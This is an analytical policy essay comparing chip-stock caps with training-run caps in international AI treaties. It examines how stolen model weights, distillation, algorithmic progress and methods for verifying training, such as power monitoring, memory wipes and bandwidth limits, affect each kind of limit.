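# Limits on AI Chip Stocks and Limits on Training Runs in Treaties Where Model Weights Can Be Stolen

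## The two kinds of limit and what theft changes

An international treaty could restrain artificial intelligence (AI) by limiting computation, because advanced AI depends on large numbers of specialised chips that inspectors can try to find and count. One basic design is a training-run cap, which forbids or licenses the training of any model above a set amount of computation and relies on a ledger of declared and approved runs. The other is a chip-stock cap, which limits the total computing speed of the AI chips in each state, whatever their owners use them for. No treaty of either kind is in force, and most published plans mix the two. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed limits on the size of training runs and a programme to locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their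 use. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours halting the race to superhuman AI. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

A cap on chip stocks may remain more effective than a cap on training runs after someone steals a trained model. The thief has not trained anything, so the ledger contains no training run to question, but the thief still needs chips to run the model and more chips to improve it. No such treaty exists to observe, so the evidence on this claim consists of treaty drafts, arithmetic, estimates and precedents from older agreements.

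### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model consists mainly of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. During training, a program runs the model on enormous amounts of data and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model without having to train it.

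Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Post-training changes the weights by training an existing model further, for instance on examples of good answers (fine-tuning) or by rewarding successful attempts at a task (reinforcement learning). A thief who wants to adapt a stolen model can therefore start with post-training and skip the long first stage.

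A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), collected cost estimates for the models of that time. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, so the money that trained GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. According to RAND, the only other things a thief needs are computation for inference and the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief may be able to work it out from them.

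Weights take up a lot of space. The files can run to terabytes, which gives a defender something to watch for on the way out. For a person with unthrottled access, though, copying them would be trivial, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*

### Why treaties count computation

Treaty drafters would like to limit what models can do, but nobody can yet reliably measure dangerous ability before a model exists, so they limit computation instead. More computation has generally meant more capable models, and computation needs hardware. Frontier AI development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which is why Scher and colleagues consider verification practical. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, made the related argument in 2026 that policy can durably shape who has large amounts of computing power, but not who has algorithms or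 training data.

Computation is only a loose stand-in for capability. Algorithms and data improve, so a fixed amount of computation produces a more capable model each year, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. IFP's own figures also suggest that a very large advantage in chips produces only a fairly modest lead in time. IFP credits export controls with giving the United States about ten times China's AI computing power, and links that advantage to a capability lead of about eight months. It estimates that raising the advantage to well over a hundredfold would add several more months.

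Computation is measured in two easily confused units. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, measures a total amount of computation, such as everything that went into training a model. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a group of chips, as kilometres per hour measures speed and kilometres measures distance. One NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, runs at about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision (a standard level of numerical detail). That speed defines one H100-equivalent, the unit for adding up chips of different makes.

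Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If chips in practice reach 40% of their rated speed, 1,000 H100s finish a run of that size in about 29 days, and 100 H100s need nearly ten months. A training-run cap treats the two cases alike because the total computation is the same. A chip-stock cap of 100 H100s would allow the run but make it slow. The total also keeps growing for as long as the chips operate, so 1,000 chips could complete about twelve such runs in a year. A chip-stock cap, measured in FLOP/s, therefore limits the pace of AI work but not its eventual total, while a training-run cap, measured in FLOP, limits the size of each run but not how many chips a state may own.

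### Three things a treaty might limit

Whether theft defeats a treaty depends on the treaty's purpose. Its drafters may care about who has a given model, how many copies of it run, or how fast anyone improves it.

A training-run cap mainly limits who possesses a model. If nobody may train a model above the threshold without a licence, only licence-holders should have one, unless someone steals the weights. A chip-stock cap doesn't limit who possesses a model, before or after a theft, because weights can be stored on ordinary drives without any AI chips.

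A state with few chips can run only a few copies of a model, even a stolen one, because each copy occupies chips. This matters a lot when the danger comes from running many copies at once, such as copies that together do the work of thousands of researchers or hackers. It matters much less when a few copies could do the damage, for example by helping a small group make a weapon.

Improving a stolen model also takes chips, for post-training, experiments and training successors. A training-run cap would still formally cover a thief's later runs above the threshold, but inspectors would have to find them to enforce it. The stolen model may also speed up the thief's research. IFP expects that if an American company trains a model that can fully automate AI research, foreign adversaries will probably prioritise stealing its weights, since they could use it to automate the training of their own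 models. The thief would then have much of the research labour as well as the model, and chips would be one of the main remaining limits on further progress.

A limit is leakage-robust if it still constrains a party after weights or methods have been stolen. Methods belong in the definition because they are harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes know-how spread across source code, documents, conversations and people's heads, some of which can leak in a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. Stolen methods weaken both chip-stock caps and training-run caps, since a party with better algorithms gets more capability out of the same FLOP and chips. Any advantage a chip-stock cap may have is therefore mostly against stolen weights.

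Developers can also copy a model's abilities without a break-in, by training their own model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Three American security agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). IFP cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to the US lead, though the companies behind that estimate have an interest in the answer. Distillation lets the copier skip much of the expensive training that a ledger would record, but the copier still needs chips. IFP notes that a model gains less from distillation the smaller it is relative to its teacher, so a shortage of chips limits distillation too.

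How well a limit still works after model weights are stolen is therefore a matter of degree and must be judged separately for each aim. A cap on chip stocks may limit quite well how many copies of a stolen model can run, but do nothing to prevent a thief from possessing the model.

### How well developers protect weights

The question matters in practice because developers cannot keep their weights safe. Security is usually measured on a five-level scale that RAND set out in 2024 after interviewing more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level describes the attackers that a system can probably stop.

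| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

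SL4 and SL5 matter most for a treaty between rival powers, because the likely thief is a state. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The experts disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the measures listed for SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Companies do not publish their security level. Thiergart (May 2025), co-leader of a cross-industry task force on SL5, gave a personal estimate in *Security* that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3, a few of the most advanced were perhaps starting on SL4, and some were much further behind. IFP wrote in 2026 that well-resourced, state-backed attackers can currently steal model weights and that AI companies cannot prevent it.

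In its 2025 safety policy, the leading AI laboratory Anthropic tested its security standard for more dangerous models, ASL-3, against non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to maintain or improve those protections and to fund "moonshot" research into stopping the world's best-resourced attackers. It recommends security at roughly SL4 for the whole industry, but Anthropic cannot commit to following that recommendation alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic reasons that some costly commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since a company that acted alone might fall behind.

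In the same policy, Anthropic writes that actors bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime need not count as threats to each other's weights. A leakage-robust treaty rests on the opposite assumption, that a party may sign the treaty and still steal weights.

Better protection is being developed, but it is mostly still at the planning stage. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first revision of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, drafted guidance for the US standards agency NIST, which would be voluntary for private companies. The most optimistic assessment is RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which concludes that proven technology is now enough to build SL5 facilities for running trained models. By IFP's account, RAND put the cost at $37–50 million for a proof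 of concept and $277–345 million for an enterprise-scale version, which is not much by the industry's standards. Inconvenience is a bigger drawback, because such a centre has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It therefore suits national security work better than a service with a billion users. RAND was still urging others to begin detailed design and prototyping.

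Confirmed losses are few. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. A later loss involved only partial weights, and they came from a hosting company rather than a frontier laboratory. In October 2026, intruders twice broke into the systems of Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators attributed the attack to a criminal group seeking money. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the intruders had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights.

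The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in the spring of 2026, a few contractors at outside vendors obtained an access key and used Anthropic's models beyond their assigned work. The models included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Nobody took the weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. It could do so because it still controlled the model, but it could not have recalled copied weights.

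No laboratory or government appears to have confirmed the theft of a complete set of weights from a current, closed frontier model. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public.

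## How a treaty limits and checks training runs

A cap on training runs needs thresholds, a procedure for approving runs and a way to detect undeclared runs. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) covers all three, and its Article IV is detailed enough to follow a single run through the system.

Under Article IV, anyone may train a model using less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without telling the authorities. Above that threshold, a run needs approval and monitoring, and above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP the draft bans it. For post-training, the ban begins at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

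The draft defines a training run broadly, as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, so fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count as well as the long first stage. It counts either the raw number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't get under a threshold by using less precise arithmetic. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that 50 to 100 models had already used more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Many of these models have public weights, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but the lower limit is meant to stop anyone from improving them greatly.

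### One run from declaration to pause

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, half the maximum. On 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, this takes about 15 days.

Before the run starts, the company's government must report it to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's inspectorate. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The inspectorate's staff examine the code and data under supervision, if necessary at the training site, and the company keeps a log of what they see. If the company doesn't give them enough access, they can refuse the run. They also agree in advance on small changes the company may make during the run, and the company reports each one it makes.

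Inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing at the facility. Either country's inspectors can refuse or ask for changes. The inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist that the inspectorate maintains. They may not take away any data or storage devices.

The inspectorate can monitor the run during training and ask for checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through) and the finished model. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause of this run or a whole class of runs until it considers them safe. The order would have to come quickly, because the same run would take about three and a half hours with 100,000 H100s. The inspectors would therefore probably need to agree on stopping points beforehand.

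The reports, approvals and checkpoints that the inspectorate collects amount to a ledger, though the draft doesn't use that word. The inspectorate shares information about declared runs with the United States and China, which also do their own verification. A state that discovers a run above the thresholds must report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the inspectorate's approval.

This procedure gives each of two rival powers a veto over every sizeable training run in the member states. It also lets foreign inspectors read commercially valuable code, and Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information.

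### Where four proposals set the line

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Only four set thresholds: the MIRI draft, a plan for a global "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. The MIRI figures below match the draft, and the others are as Koopmanschap and Barten report them.

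| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above | Rule for post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Ban above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Licence for changes that increase capability |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | No figure |

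The strictest ban starts at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and the loosest at 10<sup>27</sup>, a thousand times higher. At 40% of rated speed, 100,000 H100s reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about seven hours, 10<sup>25</sup> in about three days and 10<sup>27</sup> in nearly ten months. Only the MIRI draft would have banned the training of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of its time, which took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 models had passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have banned runs of that size, while Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would have licensed them, up to a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

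Scher and colleagues set their thresholds below the level at which they expected models to become dangerous, leaving some room for algorithms to improve.

### Telling training from inference

The record of training runs contains only what people declare. Under the MIRI draft, large groups of chips sit in declared facilities, where they may keep running existing models, so inspectors need a way to detect whether an operator is secretly using them for training.

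Inspectors can already visit a data centre and count its chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated the readiness of 20 ways to govern AI hardware and put physical inspection among those that states could use today. But a rack of chips looks much the same whatever it is computing. The size of a job is also a poor clue. Large training runs use thousands of chips for many days, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rated this test poorly because a state could divide a large job into smaller ones that wouldn't look suspicious.

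**Limits on links between racks.** When many racks train one model, they must keep combining their changes to the weights. For a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, a full set of changes is a terabyte. An ordinary data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second carries this in 20 seconds, but a link limited to 10 megabytes per second needs about 28 hours. Text at a million tokens per second needs only a few megabytes per second. Inspectors could therefore limit and measure the data rate between racks, which would greatly slow training while leaving most text services usable. The main drawbacks are rewiring and the loss of services that move a lot of data, such as video.

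Ansari thinks external limits of this kind are feasible with more engineering, but that limits built into the chips are still speculative. The main weakness is that researchers are finding ways to train with less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and that nobody has published an analysis of which data rate would block frontier training but still allow legitimate scientific computing. Scher and Thiergart describe a variant that restricts which direction data can travel. Inference passes data from a model's early layers to its later ones, but training also sends corrections backwards, so a one-way link would permit only inference. The link would probably need custom equipment, and they are unsure how easily an operator could fool it.

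Inspectors can set back a secret training run with regular memory wipes, in which the operator erases everything and reloads only an approved model. Training stores its results in memory as altered weights, so each wipe destroys the run's progress. To verify the erasure, the inspector sends a short seed, from which the operator's machines calculate enough numbers to fill the memory. The inspector then asks for the contents of random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them, so correct answers show that the numbers are stored there and have replaced the earlier contents.

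*Memory Wipes*, by the engineering company Amodo Design, reports early tests of this method. The company's engineers tried the procedure on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, and measured speeds on a server with NVIDIA H200 chips. Scaling up from these tests, they estimate that wiping one compute tray of NVIDIA's larger GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without its disks, or about 3% of the tray's working time if done daily. Wiping the disks too would take about 24 hours, so a daily wipe would leave almost no time for work. A practical system would therefore probably have to keep disks away from the AI chips. Every wipe also misses a little memory, and the engineers have yet to work out how to wipe other equipment, such as network switches.

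**Re-running sampled work.** Inspectors can record what goes into and out of the chips, then re-run randomly chosen jobs to see whether they give the same results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) sketches such a scheme, in which tamper-evident taps log random samples of the traffic. A small sample is enough to detect cheating that involves many jobs. If inspectors re-run a fraction *p* of all jobs and *n* jobs are illicit, the chance that they miss all the illicit jobs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If they re-run one job in 1,000, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 3,000 illicit jobs.

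Re-running this share of the work takes about 0.1% as much computation as the original jobs, but it also requires the taps and software that makes results repeatable. Inspectors must also approve the model and code beforehand, because a matching result shows only that the declared program ran, and that program could itself be a training run.

Secrecy is a harder problem, since neither side wants to hand over its data or trust the other's equipment. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) proposed that the taps record only hashes, short fingerprints that can confirm what the data was without revealing it. An inspector could later demand the original data and check it in a facility that keeps it private. The method is still at the design stage, and the paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much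 as a small team of engineers for a few months.

**Cryptographic proofs.** During a declared run, a developer can save snapshots of the weights and a record of the data used between them. An inspector repeats one stretch of the training and checks that it leads from one snapshot to the next. This tests whether a declared run matches its description, but it can't by itself reveal an undeclared run. Zero-knowledge proofs let an operator demonstrate that a program ran correctly without showing the inspector the weights or data. They take a great deal of computation, and Ansari cites an earlier judgement that they are too inefficient for checking training. Proving only a sample of outputs could help. If a proof took a million times as much computation as the work it covers, an operator who set aside 0.1% of its chips could still prove one output in a billion.

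Ansari classes proofs of training as still requiring research, meaning that they are plausible but have no working prototypes. Ansari puts meters inside chips that would count FLOP directly in the same category. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres.

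**Power measurement** has been tested further than most methods because a meter clamped to a cable works without relying on data from the chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by one H200 for 23.4 hours. A program learned the pattern of permitted work and flagged everything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Earlier detectors, which learned from examples of training instead, were about 97% accurate in ordinary tests, but their detection rate fell as low as 43% against some unfamiliar ways of disguising training.

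This result is encouraging, but the test was small, using a single chip and a model of only 168 million parameters. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work at the start, because a corrupted one can make the monitor miss training with no sign of a problem.

A power meter for a whole building would be easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of large training runs, in which chips alternate about once a second between heavy computation and communication. In simulations, their method recognised at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring caught at least 87% of such runs.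 In small-scale tests, training with that disguise also needed roughly two to four times as much computation to reach the same result. Nobody has yet shown that the method works as well in a real data centre, where other machines may have a similar rhythm.

If the available verification methods don't give enough assurance, Article VII of the MIRI draft requires the operator to switch the chips off, and inspectors then check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten think declared facilities are controllable partly for this reason. If verification were still immature, ordinary users would then lose their AI services, provided the treaty's members were willing to shut data centres down.

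### The case for limiting runs

A cap on training runs restricts the step that creates a more dangerous model. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before such a model exists, because after that a treaty would have to control inference as well. They think it is much easier to verify that nobody is making a new model than that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous, such as research towards its own successor. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is a partial precedent. It limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons to hinder the development of larger warheads.

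A limit on training runs also lets ordinary computing continue, whereas a cap on chips restricts harmless and dangerous work alike. Weather forecasting and answering questions with an existing chatbot are not training, so they don't count against any allowance, however many chips they use. Small training runs don't count either. On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s take about a week to reach the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold, and hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident.

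A run limit can also make exceptions for particular purposes. The MIRI draft lets the inspectorate authorise safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, in some cases above the general ban's threshold. These exceptions work only if the inspectorate can tell a specialised medical model from a general one labelled as medical, so access to the code and data is very important.

Governments have some experience with compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP pose a systemic risk, and places extra duties on their developers. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report large runs until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that such rules rely on figures the developers report themselves. The rules show that a government can apply a FLOP threshold to its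 own companies, but not that rival states could enforce one against each other.

### How better algorithms erode the limit

The faster algorithms improve, the faster a fixed threshold becomes less effective. The MIRI draft cites a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the computation needed for a given ability fell about threefold a year. If it falls by a factor *r* each year, an ability that takes *C* FLOP today takes *C*/*r*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. At a threefold rate, a model that now needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need about 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> in two years. After a little over four years it would need less than 10<sup>22</sup>, and anyone could train it without even reporting the run.

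Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same study, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Scher and colleagues worry about such jumps because a treaty body might have very little warning.

Most newer estimates are higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two to six times a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a rate of about six. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between two and 50. Soon after publishing the draft, MIRI's governance team found a much faster rate of 16 to 60 times a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). That paper compares the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least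 computation. Unlike the study by Ho and colleagues, it includes progress in post-training.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Source of the rate | FLOP needed after two years for what takes 10<sup>24</sup> today | Time until this falls below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | *From AGI to ASI* | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2.6 years |
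| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2 years |
| 16 times | MIRI, lower figure | 3.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, higher figure | 2.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.1 years |

These rates are very uncertain because companies often don't publish how much computation they used, tests of ability soon become too easy, and some developers tune their models to the tests. MIRI expected a rate of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

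It is also unclear whether algorithms would keep improving at past rates under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that much of the measured progress came from a few innovations that help more as training runs get larger. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer was about six times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If this pattern holds for large models, some of the apparent progress in algorithms came from larger runs, and a cap that stopped runs from growing would also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes the cap. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly concludes that past gains would have been much smaller without more FLOP.

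However, the experiments used at most 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, a millionth of the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban. Epoch AI also attributes much of the progress to better training data, which a limit on FLOP does not restrict. It notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. A treaty would probably slow the erosion somewhat, but relying on this would be unwise.

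Developers can also improve a model's performance after training by letting it compute for longer before it answers. A training-run cap doesn't count this computation, which is getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms make running models at a given level of performance about three times as efficient each year.

The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the thresholds. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the inspectorate can change them immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China agree to keep it. Each reduction also brings more people under inspection. MIRI compares 16 H100s to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Such a cluster could perform 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in less than a day, so a tenfold cut in the monitoring threshold would subject much academic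 research to monitoring. If the erosion went on long enough, Scher and colleagues write, even widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and it isn't clear that anyone could monitor those.

Their draft therefore also restricts research that would make training much cheaper or allow it to happen outside monitored facilities. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and would check on these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is far more intrusive than counting FLOP, and they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea", but they don't think a limit on training would last without them.

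## What stolen weights do to a record of training runs

Suppose states A and B have signed a treaty with the thresholds that Miotti and Aguirre suggest, which require a licence for training above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and ban it above 10<sup>27</sup>. State A gets a licence to train a model with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The run takes nearly five months on 100,000 H100s at 40% of their rated speed. Agents of state B then break in and copy the weights. If the file is one terabyte and the connection carries one gigabit per second, copying takes a little over two hours.

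| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs in the ledger before the theft | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 0 |
| Large training runs in the ledger after the theft | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 0 |
| Has the model before the theft | Yes | No |
| Has the model after the theft | Yes | Yes |

The theft changes neither ledger. B's declaration of zero is true because copying a file and running a model don't count as training, so B can use the model immediately without declaring anything.

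Inspections for hidden training wouldn't help much, because B is doing only inference. Bandwidth limits, power meters and the other tools for telling training from inference would support B's account. To find the stolen model, inspectors would have to check which models run on B's declared chips.

A truthful report of zero large training runs is also easier to maintain than a false one. A state that hides a large training run must falsify its reports, and every official who knows about the run could become a whistleblower. The officials who file B's training reports need not know about the theft.

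### Post-training in small steps

B will probably want to adapt the model, for instance by removing its safeguards or training it on military tasks. This is post-training, so it does count. Under the stricter thresholds of the MIRI draft, B would have to report any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and could not lawfully carry out any post-training run above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

B could split the work into 100 runs of 9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, each starting from the weights the previous run produced. On 1,000 H100s, each run takes about six hours and the series takes 26 days. B ends up with 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of post-training, nine times the limit, and has reported nothing. If inspectors added the runs together, the total would pass the reporting threshold at the second run and the ban at the twelfth.

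It isn't clear that the draft lets them do so. Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process" that optimises a model, including iterative training. An inspectorate could therefore argue that 100 consecutive steps on the same weights are a single run. But the definition leaves open when one run ends and the next begins, and the articles on training contain no rule for adding separate runs together. The nearest provision restricts research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds. Splitting up a fine-tuning job takes no research, because developers routinely save a model, stop and restart later.

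Domestic law offers some possible remedies. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out that the EU's AI Act counts the cumulative computation used to develop a model, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. They prefer to count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training computation, either in one instance or in total.

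They derive this percentage from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's errors to the computation used to train it. They treat a 2% fall in the model's error measure as the smallest statistically reliable improvement. Under their formula, that improvement takes 0.98<sup>−1/0.15</sup>, or about 1.144, times the computation, an increase of 14.4%. They also ignore smaller amounts because a regulator could not follow every modified model. The model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

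Their rule was meant for domestic reporting and would allow a thief far too much computation. For the stolen model, 15% of the original computation is 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 750 times the MIRI draft's limit on post-training. B would need far less than that for ordinary changes. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% as much computation as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For this model, 0.01% is 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the computation in six of B's unreported runs.

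A treaty could instead count all the compute used to train a model, whoever did the training. B's altered copy would then start with A's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and would need a licence from the first step of B's training. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, went further. It covered derivatives of large models and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. If a treaty used similar wording, B could no longer truthfully declare zero, even if it left its copy unmodified.

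A rule that counts the small runs together would make B's conduct unlawful, which has some value, but it wouldn't reveal that conduct. To apply the rule, inspectors would have to know that the runs all started from the same stolen weights, and they would have no record of this for runs below the reporting threshold.

### Models that predate the treaty

The MIRI draft limits only large further training of models that predate the treaty, not their use. The same limit seems to cover a model that B steals after signature. Scher and colleagues define post-training as any run that follows a model's pre-training, the long first stage, and the definition doesn't depend on who did the pre-training. B could therefore not lawfully use more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in one run to improve the stolen model. However, their commentary explains the limit as a rule for models created before the agreement,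 which B's lawyers could cite to argue that it doesn't apply to the stolen model. B might also steal a model partway through pre-training and claim to be finishing that stage, in which case the limit would be 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, ten times higher.

On paper, the rule for old models probably covers later improvement of a stolen model, but it doesn't restrict the model's use. Scher and colleagues could tolerate that for released models partly because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence through inference alone.

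This assumption has quickly become doubtful. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. According to IFP, the letter rests partly on the claim that the companies are close to fully automating their research. IFP finds some empirical support for this claim but considers the timing uncertain. If the signatories are right, just running a stolen model could do much of the damage the treaty was meant to prevent.

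### Distillation as a second leak

B can also obtain some of the model's abilities through distillation, without stealing any weights. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes the usual procedure for language models, in which the developer collects prompts, has a stronger "teacher" model answer them, and fine-tunes a "student" model on the resulting pairs. If the teacher's reasoning is visible, the student also learns how to break a problem into steps.

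A FLOP count includes the student's training but not the much larger computation that made the teacher good. A well-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, whose developers distilled it into several smaller models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's own training at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and reports that about four billion tokens of its output are enough to distil it. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token, so for a student with 32 billion parameters the distillation takes

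6 × (3.2 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (4 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 7.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP.

This is less than a tenth of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. The table applies the same calculation to two smaller students and lists the scores Epoch AI gives them on a mathematics competition (AIME) and a set of difficult science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Computation | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, all training | 79.8% | 71.5% |
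| Student, 32 billion parameters | 7.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, distillation only | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student, 7 billion parameters | 1.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, distillation only | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 3.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, distillation only | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The comparison makes distillation look better than it is, because the students started as trained models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. A cumulative count would include that earlier training. Smaller students also score much lower, and distilled models may do well on a few tests but less well in general.

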